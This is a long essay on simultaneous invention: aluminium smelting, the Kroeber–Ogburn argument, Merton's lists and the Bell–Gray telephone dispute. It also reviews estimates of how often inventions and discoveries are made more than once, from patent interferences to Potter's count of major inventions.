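# Simultaneous invention and what sets the timing of technology

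## What is simultaneous invention, and what argument rests on it?

Simultaneous invention happens when people working independently make the same invention at nearly the same time. Historians, sociologists and inventors have pointed to such cases for well over a century. Many conclude that an invention is made once the knowledge, materials, tools and demand for it exist, and that the inventor's talent has little effect on the date. Aluminium smelting is a good first case because its records are detailed, and they fit that conclusion less neatly than they first seem to.

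Aluminium is the most plentiful metal in the earth's crust, but it binds oxygen so strongly that nobody finds it in metallic form. In the early 1880s producers extracted it with metallic sodium, at great cost, and Distillations' *Aluminum* puts world output in 1884 at 3.6 tonnes. On 23 February 1886 Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate of Oberlin College in Ohio, ran a current for several hours through a solution of aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride of sodium and aluminium. When he broke open the cooled melt he found several small silvery globules, which his old chemistry professor confirmed were aluminium. That spring in France, Paul Héroult, born in the same year as Hall, independently got the metal from the same mixture.

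Several things had recently become available to both inventors. The American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum* mentions a maturing applied electrochemistry, a new interest in fluorine compounds, a prize that every inventor knew about, and large dynamos, which turn mechanical work into electric current. The dynamo usually gets most of the credit. Zénobe Gramme had shown in 1871 how to raise its voltage and steady its current, and the Oberlin chemist Norman Craig describes the 1886 process as a direct application of dynamos and water power.

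But Hall had no dynamo. He made his first aluminium with homemade batteries, which used up about a pound of zinc for every ounce of metal. (Héroult did have a dynamo, for which his mother paid 50,000 francs.) The German chemist Robert Bunsen had the same basic type of battery in 1854, when he reported making small amounts of aluminium by electrolysis. Henri Sainte-Claire Deville presented the same result in Paris a week later, so this was also a simultaneous invention. Deville then gave the method up because zinc cost too much. In 1859 he found that cryolite dissolves aluminium oxide. Much of what Hall needed for his woodshed experiment was therefore available about 27 years before he did it, though according to Distillations, details of the heating and the electrodes came later. Cheap electricity mattered mainly because, with a dynamo, someone could hope to sell the metal.

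The two men also drew on a shared body of knowledge about aluminium. Héroult had read Deville's book on the metal at fifteen. Hall's professor, Frank Jewett, had known Friedrich Wöhler, one of the first chemists to isolate it, and showed his students a sample. In this field, "independent" means only that neither inventor learned of the invention from the other.

### Terms, and the problem of what to date

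A *multiple* is an invention or discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. The term comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). A *singleton* is one that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group made. We often can't be sure, because a rival who hears of the first success will often stop work and leave no trace. In a passage that the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including the apparent singletons.

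The *gap* is the time between the first and second independent achievements, and it can be long. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1865, and three botanists arrived at the same principles in 1900, so that multiple has a gap of 35 years.

A *prerequisite* is anything that must exist before someone can make the invention. The last prerequisite to arrive is the *pacing constraint*, since it sets the earliest possible date. The *waiting time* runs from the arrival of that prerequisite to the invention. For the aeroplane, Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) takes the pacing constraint to be an engine with enough power for its weight, which existed by about 1880, and gives the late 1880s as the earliest feasible date for powered flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, some fifteen years after the feasible date and a little over twenty after the engine.

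*Counterfactual delay* is how much later an invention would have come if its first inventor had not made it. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives the usual thought experiment that if Einstein had died in childhood, someone else would have come up with relativity. Nobody can observe how much later that would have been. For a true multiple, the gap between the first and second inventions is an upper limit on the delay, because the second inventor would have made the invention anyway. This limit is not available for a singleton, which has no second inventor.

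The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a searcher, or a whole field, makes an invention that nobody has made yet. If twenty people each have a 1 per cent chance of making an invention in any year, the field's hazard rate is about 18 per cent and the average wait is about five and a half years. The Roots of Progress' essay *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long…"* treats invention as a chance process that speeds up with economic pressure and with the number of able people free to work. On this view, we would expect near-simultaneous invention when the rate is very high.

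All of these measures depend on which event one dates. An invention passes through at least four stages: an idea, a working model, a practical product and deployment at scale. In the aluminium case, the choice of event changes which man came first. Hall leads if one compares the first firmly dated metal, but Héroult leads by 77 days if one compares patent applications, since Hall did not apply until 9 July 1886. Héroult's date is also slightly uncertain. The Chemical Engineer's *Paul Héroult and Charles Hall* says he filed in France on 23 April, while the American Chemical Society says the French authorities granted the patent that day. Beck (2014), in *Hall and Héroult and the Discovery of Aluminum Electrolysis*, gives both versions. Filing seems more likely, but if the patent was granted that day, Héroult must have had his process earlier than most accounts allow. In the United States,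 Hall secured priority with testimony from his family and Jewett, and with two postmarked letters to his brother.

The practical product came later, in 1888, when Hall's company made its first commercial aluminium and sold it at $4.86 a pound. By 1893 the price had fallen to 78 cents. World output in 1900 was about 4,700 tonnes, according to the figures Beck reproduces.

Under a strict standard of practicality, an invention that seems simultaneous can be credited to a single team. The Roots of Progress holds that a device too slow, costly or unreliable for real use is only a prototype. On that view John Mauchly and Presper Eckert invented the computer with ENIAC, the fully electronic machine they completed in 1945, because it multiplied over 2,000 times faster than IBM's electromechanical calculator at Harvard. Anyone who counts working models would have to add the IBM machine, Konrad Zuse's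 Z3 and the Atanasoff–Berry computer, and so would call the computer a simultaneous invention. Neither standard is wrong, but a writer who dates one invention by its idea and its rival by its product can make the gap between them nearly any length. Dating the rival by its deployment makes the gap longer still. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) complains that people jump between such time scales and so make badly wrong predictions. He estimates that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes twenty years or more to spread.

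### Four kinds of prerequisite

Prerequisites can be sorted into four kinds, which follow fairly closely the "gates" in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, an essay from The Roots of Progress.

- **Knowledge.** Antibiotics had to wait for the germ theory of disease. Hall and Héroult needed a working knowledge of electrolysis in molten salts.
- **Materials and components.** Builders could put up skyscrapers only once they had cheap steel girders. Hall lined his crucible with graphite after the clay had spoiled his first attempts, and he could get large graphite rods because an electrical firm in nearby Cleveland made them.
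- **Instruments and manufacturing.** Ships could signal in detail with flags only when they carried telescopes to read them. Many machines, probably including the bicycle, needed precision machining for their gears and bearings.
- **Demand and money.** Korean printers had movable type before Gutenberg, but it found too small a market to spread. For aluminium, Deville's costly metal had already shown that buyers existed.

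Demand is often a real prerequisite, as Deville's retreat from electrolysis shows, but the category is easy to stretch. Anyone who can count weak demand, scarce money or social disapproval as a missing prerequisite can explain any late invention after the fact, which makes the claim that inventions come when their prerequisites are in place untestable. According to The Roots of Progress, good evidence for a pacing constraint would include a strong motive, several earlier attempts that fell short, a measurable shortfall, and a new technology that removed it. Aluminium fits reasonably well, since Bunsen and Deville had tried electrolysis, the obstacle was the price of current, and the dynamo lowered it. But this makes the dynamo the pacing constraint on an aluminium industry, not on Hall's production of aluminium globules.

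### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that people build on multiples usually runs together several claims, which are easier to judge apart:

1. Independent people reach the same invention close together.
2. Shared conditions that had recently arrived explain this best.
3. So the inventor's ability mattered little to the date.
4. So greater intelligence would have brought the invention little earlier.

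Merton states the second claim carefully, writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn to the problem. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly moves towards the third claim. He reasons that if discoveries were inevitable, discoverers should be interchangeable, and he thinks the record supports this. The fourth claim matters for estimating how much faster technology would advance with more capable inventors, human or artificial.

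Each step of the argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The first depends partly on how common simultaneous invention is. As Clancy points out, a list of striking cases proves that it can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

Even if simultaneous inventions are common, recent shared conditions might not explain them. If many people search for many things over many years, some will make the same invention at about the same time by luck, without any new prerequisite.

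Even if shared conditions explain the timing, ability may still have mattered, because those conditions may have put the invention within reach of only a few people. Hall and Héroult were both unusually resourceful experimenters who built much of their own apparatus. Merton pointed out that historians know who succeeded but usually don't know how many others tried and failed, or how good they were. He warned that if a funding agency cut the number of researchers on a problem to one to avoid duplication, it might find that the discovery was far from inevitable. He held that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so others would eventually have made the same discoveries, but only through the combined work of many people.

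The last of the four steps, from the inventor's small effect on the date to the small value of greater intelligence, is the weakest. Without Hall, the world would still have had the aluminium process from Héroult about two months later. But a much abler chemist could have used the fifteen years since Gramme's dynamo, or the 27 since Deville dissolved aluminium oxide in cryolite, to find it sooner. The possible gain from a better inventor is therefore closer to those years of waiting than to the two-month gap between two similar inventors. In the example of the twenty searchers, doubling each person's yearly chance cuts the average wait from five and a half years to three, even though removing any one of them would make little difference. Greater ability might also have produced the dynamo sooner, since most prerequisites are inventions too.

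### Kroeber against the heroic theory

The argument was meant to defeat the *heroic theory* of invention, which credits the main advances to exceptional individuals. The theory survives in the stories of Edison and the light bulb, Bell and the telephone, and the Wrights at Kitty Hawk. The legal scholar Mark Lemley remarks in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that any schoolchild can recite them. If the theory were correct, the date of an invention would depend heavily on when the right person happened to be born.

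The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917), in *The Superorganic*, made the best-known early case against it. He was arguing more broadly against explaining civilisation by heredity, a habit he saw in racial theories of history and in eugenics, and he used multiples as evidence that culture follows its own course. His examples included Bell and Elisha Gray filing patent documents for the telephone within hours of each other, Priestley and Scheele discovering oxygen, and Adams and Le Verrier predicting Neptune. He also credited aluminium to Hall, Héroult and the Cowles company, although Cowles made an alloy of aluminium and copper. Five years later the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 cases, and Merton afterwards compiled his own.

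Kroeber argued that able people turn up at a regular rate in any large population, so their presence cannot explain why one age invents more than another. He did not deny that genius exists or that people inherit it. But he wrote that a hundred Aristotles among the cave-dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century. By his reasoning, if Darwin had been born fifty years later, Alfred Russel Wallace would have reached the idea of natural selection first, and if Darwin had been born fifty years earlier, the idea would not have come to him or the world would have ignored it.

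Kroeber's argument is weakest in the case of Mendel, who discovered the laws of heredity in 1865. Kroeber insisted that Mendelian heredity dates from 1900, when the world was ready for it, and could have been discovered only then. He keeps his rule by dating the idea's acceptance instead of its discovery, but if he can do that, no early discovery could ever count against the rule.

The linguist Edward Sapir replied in the same year, in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*. He thought Kroeber had shrewdly picked his examples from science and invention, where individuals are easiest to replace, and would have had a harder time with religion or art. He also traced the inevitability to a different source, largely the objective world, which is the same for everyone who investigates it. The aluminium story fits this well, since Hall tried the fluorides of calcium, magnesium, potassium and sodium before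 he came to cryolite, and any chemist in any country would have found the same ones useless. The sameness of nature explains why two people reach the same answer, but explaining why they reach it in the same year still requires either recent shared conditions or luck.

Kroeber's point about the steady supply of talent is a good argument about history, because a roughly constant quantity cannot account for bursts of invention. But because the supply was roughly constant, his point doesn't show what would happen if it rose sharply, as in the fourth step. The cave-dwelling Aristotles lacked every prerequisite at once. A harder test of the argument would put a hundred of them in 1871, with Deville's book and a Gramme dynamo.

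## What do the lists of multiple discoveries contain, and can they be trusted?

Kroeber argued against the heroic theory from about a dozen examples, and a sceptic could reply that so few cases in three centuries might be coincidences. Sociologists responded with much longer lists. These leave no doubt that multiple discoveries occur, but they are weaker evidence about dates, because the compilers often matched inventions loosely and recorded only the successes.

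### The three main lists

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the first long list in 1922, in an article called *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They worked from histories of the sciences and of practical mechanics, and where the histories disagreed they followed the usual account. The list has 148 entries, most of them in science, including 27 in mathematics, 21 in chemistry and 16 in astronomy. Only 13 are in the group for mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine and the reaper. Other devices, including the telescope and the telephone, appear under physics and electricity, but devices and practical processes still make up only about a third of the list. People often cite it as evidence about technology, but duplicate discoveries in science, such as two proofs of the same theorem, are not much like duplicate inventions.

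Ogburn and Thomas's list also contains mistakes. They date Héroult's aluminium process to 1887, a year late. They also credit five men, including Humphry Davy, with solving the problem of respiration in 1777, but Davy was born in 1778.

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined a larger set, which Merton described in 1961. Most accounts give its size as 264, but some give 261, including an essay that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes. The correct figure is 264, the total of the counts in Merton's own breakdown. The lower figure probably comes from leaving out the three largest cases, one discovery that seven people made and two that nine people made.

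The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, gives 579 multiples as the basis of his 1979 study.

| Independent discoverers | Ogburn and Thomas (1922) | Merton (1961) | Simonton (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 179 | 449 |
| 3 | 36 | 51 | 104 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 148 | 264 | 579 |

Much larger totals are also attributed to Simonton. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, writes that Simonton merged the Ogburn–Thomas list with several similar ones to reach 1,546 cases, and another account gives 1,434. The three lists in the table contain at most 991 discoveries, and fewer once duplicates are removed. So the larger totals either include other lists or are counts of something other than discoveries. The figure of 579 is safer because it is Simonton's own.

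### What Ogburn thought about ability

Ogburn reprinted the list in a book the same year, and he was less of a determinist there than the list's reputation suggests. He accepted that inventors come from the upper end of the range of mental ability, and that a whole population would produce more inventions if its inborn ability improved.

Ogburn denied that a rise in the number of inventions must mean that people have better brains. They may have better training or simply more to invent with. As far as he could tell from skeletons, human beings had changed little since the last ice age, while invention had sped up enormously. Need could not explain the change either, because people in earlier times wanted just as urgently to stop babies dying but lacked the means. He therefore concluded that invention depends more on the existing culture than on necessity.

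According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn had earlier been impressed by the possibilities of eugenics but moved away from it after 1914 under the influence of Kroeber and other anthropologists.

The aeroplane needed much besides its engine, and Ogburn could not say why it had not come ten years earlier. He thought that nobody could describe the conditions for an invention fully enough to fix its date closely, and that people call the part they can't describe chance. He did the most to popularise the list, but he did not think it showed that inventions arrive on schedule, and he did not think that extra ability would be wasted.

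### Were the inventions the same, and were they independent?

Ogburn and Thomas credit five men with the law of conservation of energy, four of them in 1847. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied this case closely and concluded that it was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" (quoted in Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*). In his account, the ideas and experiments appeared rapidly and untidily, and others soon put the theory together from them. The pioneers had different parts of it, and their work looks like one discovery mainly to people who already know the finished law.

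The count also depends on how finely one divides a discovery. Mayer and Joule appear under conservation of energy and again in the next entry, for the mechanical equivalent of heat. Cailletet and Pictet appear once for liquefying oxygen and again for a method of liquefying gases.

The problem is worse for technology. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that a broad label can make inventions that differ in substance look like the same invention. The 1922 list has many broad labels. Under "flying machine" it pairs the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, whose unmanned models flew in 1896 but whose full-sized aircraft crashed into the Potomac in 1903. The label "incandescent electric light" is so loose that a compiler can nearly always find a second inventor for it. The 1922 list has Jobard and de Changy together in 1838 and J. W. Starr in 1846,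 while Clancy, who gives the light bulb as a standard example of a multiple, instead names Edison, Swan and the Russian inventor Alexander Lodygin.

Matching discoveries are easier to identify in mathematics, because theorems have exact statements that can be compared. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, a particular sequence of fractions, and the historians whom Whitty cites judge that they did so independently. Their results came out in 1712 and 1713. Both men were already dead by then, so the one-year gap reflects their editors' timing rather than when they made the discovery.

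Two people can make exactly the same discovery without making it independently. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved what mathematicians call Wedderburn's little theorem, but they were at the same institution at the time and in close contact. The 1922 list includes Galileo as a claimant to the telescope, though he built his in 1609 after hearing of the Dutch one.

The vulcanisation of rubber is a more awkward case. Charles Goodyear found in 1839 that heating rubber with sulphur keeps it from going sticky in summer and brittle in winter. Thomas Hancock patented the process in England before Goodyear did, but he had already examined samples of Goodyear's rubber and noticed traces of sulphur. Hancock still needed skill to work out the process himself, but the samples had shown him that it was possible, which is often the most valuable information an inventor can have, and had given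 him a clue that sulphur was the main ingredient. We therefore can't infer much from the date of his patent about when England would have had vulcanised rubber without Goodyear.

### Gaps and missing cases

Many entries on these lists are not simultaneous. By Ogburn and Thomas's dates, the first two discoverers share a year in about a third of the cases and are ten or more years apart in at least thirty. The dates for one method of computing logarithms are 147 years apart. Archimedes and Simon Stevin are both listed for the principle of hydrostatics, though they worked about eighteen centuries apart. Merton's set is similar. About 20 per cent of its multiples fell within one year and another 18 per cent within two, while 34 per cent took ten years or longer.

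Ogburn and Thomas thought that most of the widely separated cases had special explanations, such as the neglect of Mendel's paper. Even if they were right, the long gaps weaken the argument about timing. When two discoveries are more than a century apart, they can't show that conditions had just become ripe for the second, because conditions were already good enough for the first.

The lists also leave out every discovery that only one person made. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, complained that Ogburn had not listed unduplicated inventions for comparison. Ogburn had anticipated this objection and agreed that someone could compile a striking list of such inventions, but he thought it would mean little, because nobody has reason to make an invention again once it is widely known.

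Ogburn is right that a singleton doesn't prove the invention depended on one person, but it doesn't prove the opposite either.

Merton tried to get around this by treating singletons as discoveries that others would have made if someone had not made them first. One of his arguments, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among the more plausible, is that scientists worry so much about priority that they must expect rivals to make the same discovery soon. That is decent evidence about crowded fields, where people can name their competitors, but much weaker evidence about a subject on which only one person is working. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", and it is hard to see what discovery could count against it.

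The omissions don't all favour one side. Simonton concluded that the lists may greatly undercount multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers. But they also leave out failed attempts, which Merton had warned about.

Allport also objected that even if several geniuses have an idea at once, somebody still needs the capacity to have it. He added that a small shift in a population's average intelligence could greatly change the number of people at the very top. The arithmetic is right, and it fits Ogburn's concession that more ability would mean more inventions. But Allport relied on claims about inborn differences between races, and between mountain communities and other Americans, for which he had no good evidence.

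His best-known illustration also undermines his argument. He imagined sending engineers, chemists and mechanics from New York to Australia with empty hands, and supposed that they would build a creditable civilisation in a few years. Perhaps they would, but they would bring several centuries of accumulated knowledge with them. The example shows the value of knowledge as a prerequisite, but provides almost no evidence about native talent.

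### Bell and Gray, 14 February 1876

The telephone is the most famous entry on the 1922 list, with Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray as its two inventors. On 14 February 1876 Bell's lawyers filed a patent application in Washington. On the same day Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a confidential notice that an inventor intended to patent something he was still working on.

Gray's caveat and Bell's application overlap only partly. Gray described a way to send speech by varying the resistance of a circuit in step with the voice, using a rod that moved in a liquid. Bell's application has a short passage on variable resistance, but it mostly covers generating the current with a vibrating piece of iron near an electromagnet and sending several telegraph messages down one wire. Neither man had yet sent an intelligible sentence, and Lemley notes that Bell had not got his invention to work when he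 filed. Bell got it to work on 10 March, three days after he received the patent, with a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat.

Because of that resemblance, people still argue about whether the two inventions were independent. Bell and Gray already knew of each other as rivals trying to develop a telegraph that could carry several messages at once. In 1886 the patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat, though he had earlier sworn otherwise. Bell denied seeing it but admitted learning that it had to do with a wire vibrating in water. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents in 1888 by four votes to three. Bell had been working towards electrical speech since before Gray's caveat existed, so most of his application was surely his own, but there is doubt about the liquid transmitter.

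The gap of a few hours is only the time between the two filings at the patent office. Bell had signed his application on 20 January and was holding it back so that an associate could file in Britain first. The gap is much longer if we compare other dates. Philipp Reis in Germany had sent musical tones and scraps of speech by wire in 1861, and Antonio Meucci had filed a caveat for a "sound telegraph" in New York in 1871. Shared conditions might well explain why two Americans were close to a telephone in the mid-1870s, but it was luck that both filed on the same Monday.

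Ogburn and Thomas leave out Reis, Meucci, Thomas Edison, who was working on acoustic telegraphs in 1875, and anyone else who tried and failed. Adding these people would strengthen the argument from shared conditions, because telegraph companies badly wanted to fit more messages onto each wire and had drawn several able inventors to related problems.

Still, the telephone might have arrived later without Bell. Gray thought that talking by wire had little commercial value at the time, and he did not turn his caveat into a patent application that year. The gap between two inventors limits how long the invention would have been delayed without the first only if the second had reached the same stage or would have gone on to finish. Gray had written down an idea that he was in no hurry to build. Without Bell, the world might have waited months or a few years for a working telephone, and almost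 certainly longer than the few hours between the two filings.

### Lemley and his critics

Lemley uses the lists to make a legal argument. American patent law is supposed to reward inventions that other skilled people would not have found obvious. If two or more teams reach nearly every important invention at about the same time, most important patents are hard to justify on that basis. Lemley suggests that patents might still be useful because they set off races, in which the fear of losing makes inventors work faster.

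Lemley's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that Ogburn and Thomas found it rare for an inventor to have an idea that nobody else developed independently. They couldn't have found that, because they collected only duplicated inventions, and Ogburn expected that one could also make a striking list of inventions that nobody had duplicated. Lemley also reports that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But a company can infringe a broad patent years later with a rather different product, so this figure is weak evidence of how often two teams make the same invention at once.

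In a critique of Lemley's article, John Howells, who studies innovation, and Ron Katznelson, an engineer and inventor, dispute his reading of the historical cases. In Lemley's account of the light bulb, Edison merely found a better filament for a lamp that William Sawyer and Albon Man had developed. But Sawyer and Man used a thick carbon conductor with low resistance. Edison's thin, high-resistance filament needed far less current and so far less copper, which made it affordable to run many lamps from a central station. Whether the light bulb is a multiple depends on whether Edison's filament counts as an improvement or a new invention.

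Lemley kept his thesis when the *Michigan Law Review* published the article in 2012, and a loose match may be good enough for his purpose. If several people were close to an invention, one can fairly ask whether one of them deserved twenty years of exclusive rights. Dating an invention requires a closer match. Lemley calls the steamboat a classic case of independent invention and cites a history that names eight inventors, but by his own account Fulton's patent came decades after those of other claimants.

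## How often is an invention made more than once?

The long lists leave out inventions and discoveries made only once, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Several researchers have instead taken a set of discoveries or inventions that were not chosen for being made more than once, and counted how many were. Their estimates range from about 0.02 per cent to 55 per cent.

### Scientists who lost the race

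In the oldest attempt to measure how often this happens, reported in *Competition in Science*, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom (1974) asked American academics whether another scientist had ever published their discovery first. According to Clancy, the survey covered 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966, and 63 per cent said this had happened to them at least once, including 16 per cent who said it had happened more than once.

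The 63 per cent is the share of scientists who had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers so far, and the rate per discovery is much lower. When Hagstrom asked about current projects, 1.2 per cent of scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to the result. Clancy reasons that if the average scientist was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten on any given project was about 2.5 per cent. This is compatible with the career figure, since a scientist facing that chance on each project would have a 63 per cent chance of being beaten at least once after about 40 projects. Both figures rely on the scientists' own judgement that the rival's result was the same as theirs.

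Structural biology offers better data. Teams in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure secret until publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits a structure of the same protein during that time, neither team could have copied the other's from the archive. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017 for such cases and found 1,611 races, which involved about 5 per cent of the projects. They estimate that once a team has deposited its structure, there is a 2.9 per cent chance that a rival publishes before that structure is released.

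Clancy, who used an earlier version of the study, reports the 2.9 per cent as the share of proteins with more than one independent discoverer. The true share of proteins should be higher, because many deposits concern proteins whose structure someone had already published, and nobody can be first with those. In a companion article, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) kept only the first structure released for each group of closely similar proteins. About 7 per cent of these were in a race, meaning that a second team had already finished when the first one published. This is probably the most reliable rate anyone has for a kind of scientific discovery, though proteins are an unusually tidy subject, because each has one right answer and nearly everyone finds it by the same method.

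### Finding twins in the literature

Most fields have no such archive, so researchers look for signs of duplication in published papers. Clancy describes a study by Painter and colleagues of evolutionary medicine, which borrows many ideas from other fields. They listed the technical words that the field's papers had used up to 2006, then looked for new ones from 2007 to 2011. Of 3,488 new words that stayed in use, 197, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the true rate is closer to 2 to 3 per cent. Two people can also borrow the same word without having had the same idea.

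Michaël Bikard instead looked for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together, inside the same brackets. Clancy reports that Bikard found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Dividing pairs by papers gives a rate of a few hundredths of one per cent, which is too low because most of the papers could never have qualified. Each member of a pair needed at least five citations, and the method also required the full text of at least three papers citing both. Clancy argues that the true rate is still well below 3 per cent if at least one paper in a hundred met these conditions, but at exactly one in a hundred it would be nearly 4 per cent. Bikard's pairs are useful for studying multiples, but we can't use them to work out how common multiples are.

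The same is true of a newer method from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. Their program follows chains of citations and gives every paper two positions on a kind of map, one based on the earlier work it drew on and the other on the later work that drew on it. If two papers have nearly the same second position, later scientists used them in much the same way, which suggests that they report the same discovery. The method correctly pairs the two 1974 papers in which Burton Richter's and Samuel Ting's teams independently announced the J/ψ meson, a new particle. It also pairs Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles get their mass with the one by François Englert and Robert Brout.

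Among 332,518 physics papers, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs that were each other's closest match and came out in the same year. Because a closest match isn't always a good one, they checked the most prominent candidates by hand, 80 papers with more than 300 citations each. Of these, 64 met their definition of simultaneous discovery, but 30 of the 64 were matched with another paper by the same authors, which left 34 independent cases. The method is good for finding candidates, but someone still has to read the papers to confirm them. A sample of 80 very highly cited papers also can't give the rate of simultaneous discovery for physics as a whole.

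### Patents

Patents should provide a better measure, since they cover inventions and examiners compare them as part of their job. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied sooner. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds report 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides that count by the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years and gets about 0.02 per cent.

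This is the lowest figure anyone quotes, and it surely understates the rate of multiple invention. A case enters the count only if both inventors applied for a patent, the patent office noticed the conflict, and the dispute reached a decision. An inventor who found the rival's patent in time and gave up isn't counted.

Clancy's other patent estimate uses a looser test, which is whether an examiner later cited a patent as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. It takes three steps:

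1. Of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners used about 14 per cent in this way against applications filed from 2008 to 2017.
2. Many of those applicants simply narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. In another set of applications, 56 per cent met an objection of this kind at some point, while 32 per cent failed altogether. Even if every failure was due to a lack of novelty, only 57 per cent of the objections were fatal.
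3. Multiplying 14 per cent by 57 per cent gives 8 per cent.

So at most about 8 per cent of patents completely blocked a later application over roughly a decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year. Clancy is right to hesitate to put much weight on this figure. Some of the later applicants will have been copying, which inflates it as a measure of independent invention. Other inventors will have found the earlier patent and stopped work before applying, which lowers it.

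A change at the American patent office gives some evidence of how many later applicants didn't know about the earlier invention. When the office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of new applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. Most of the conflicts continued, even though the applicants could have looked up the earlier claim. Perhaps they didn't look, or were adapting something they knew about and hoped the examiner would allow it.

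### Potter's 190 major inventions

Nearly all of these studies are about ordinary papers and patents. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (June 2025), the writer Brian Potter counted multiples among famous inventions instead. He took the inventions from 1800 to 1970, about 190 of them, in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. The timeline is supposed to include only inventions with a profound and lasting effect on the world. He looked up each one to see whether anyone else had worked on it independently.

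Potter found some parallel effort for 105 of the 190, or 55 per cent. For 72, or 38 per cent of the 190, someone else had succeeded or come close. These rates are high, but well short of Lemley's claim that surveys show "almost all" significant new technologies to be simultaneous or nearly so. Potter found no parallel effort for the other 85. Some of those must have had rivals whom no historian recorded, but Lemley's claim would be true only if nearly all of them did.

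Potter sorted the parallels into three categories, each with a problem. The weakest kind is a description of the same basic idea. The transistor counts as a parallel because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like it in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent the real one. Potter accepted such descriptions only if the mechanism could plausibly have worked, but he adds that Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. The case suggests that the idea existed long before people could use it.

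Another category covers serious attempts that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst, which is broadly how Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded. Potter counts him because his approach was right. But we only know it was right because Haber and Bosch made it work, and Ostwald's failure doesn't show that he or anyone else would have done so without them. If anything, it is weak evidence that ability mattered.

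The strongest category is successes and near-successes, such as the light bulbs of Edison and Swan, but it is hard to decide whether two devices are the same invention. Potter lists the steam turbine as a multiple because Carl Gustaf de Laval built one in 1882 and Charles Parsons built another in 1884, though he notes that they were of different types. Schmookler complained about broad labels like this in 1966.

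None of the categories has a time limit, so the electric telegraph counts as a multiple partly because Francisco Salvá proposed one in 1804 and Samuel Morse began work in 1832. Potter left out inventors who plainly built on someone else's success, including Hancock with his vulcanised rubber. But he usually accepted historians' judgement that two efforts were independent, and he didn't exclude inventors merely because they might have heard of the other efforts. He decided several cases by his own judgement, and he has published the whole list so that others can dispute it.

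The rate of multiple invention did not clearly change between 1800 and 1970, and it did not differ much between mechanical, chemical, electrical and other inventions. Each group had so few inventions that only a large difference would have shown up.

### Why the figures are so far apart

| What the study counted | Share | How soon the other person had to act |
|---|---|---|
| US patent applications in a decided interference | 0.02% | While both could claim the patent |
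| Finished protein structures that a rival beat to release | 2.9% | 2 to 6 months |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine | 5.6% | Same calendar year |
| First structures of a protein with a rival team already finished | 7% | A few months |
| US patents that blocked a later application | At most 8% | About 10 years |
| Major inventions with a parallel success or near-success | 38% | No limit |
| Major inventions with any parallel effort | 55% | No limit |
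| Scientists whom a rival had ever beaten | 63% | A career so far |

The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. The strictest definition counts only cases where two people claim the same invention so exactly that a government office rules on who was first. The loosest also counts cases where somebody sketched a workable version decades earlier. Many of the 105 on Potter's list would drop out under the patent office's standard, and the 0.02 per cent would surely rise a great deal if we counted every sketch and failed attempt behind 6.3 million patents.

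The length of the period measured matters nearly as much. A chance of 2.9 per cent over a few months is a much higher rate than 8 per cent over ten years. Potter mistakenly gives the interference figure as 0.02 per cent per year, but it is a share of all applications, not a yearly rate.

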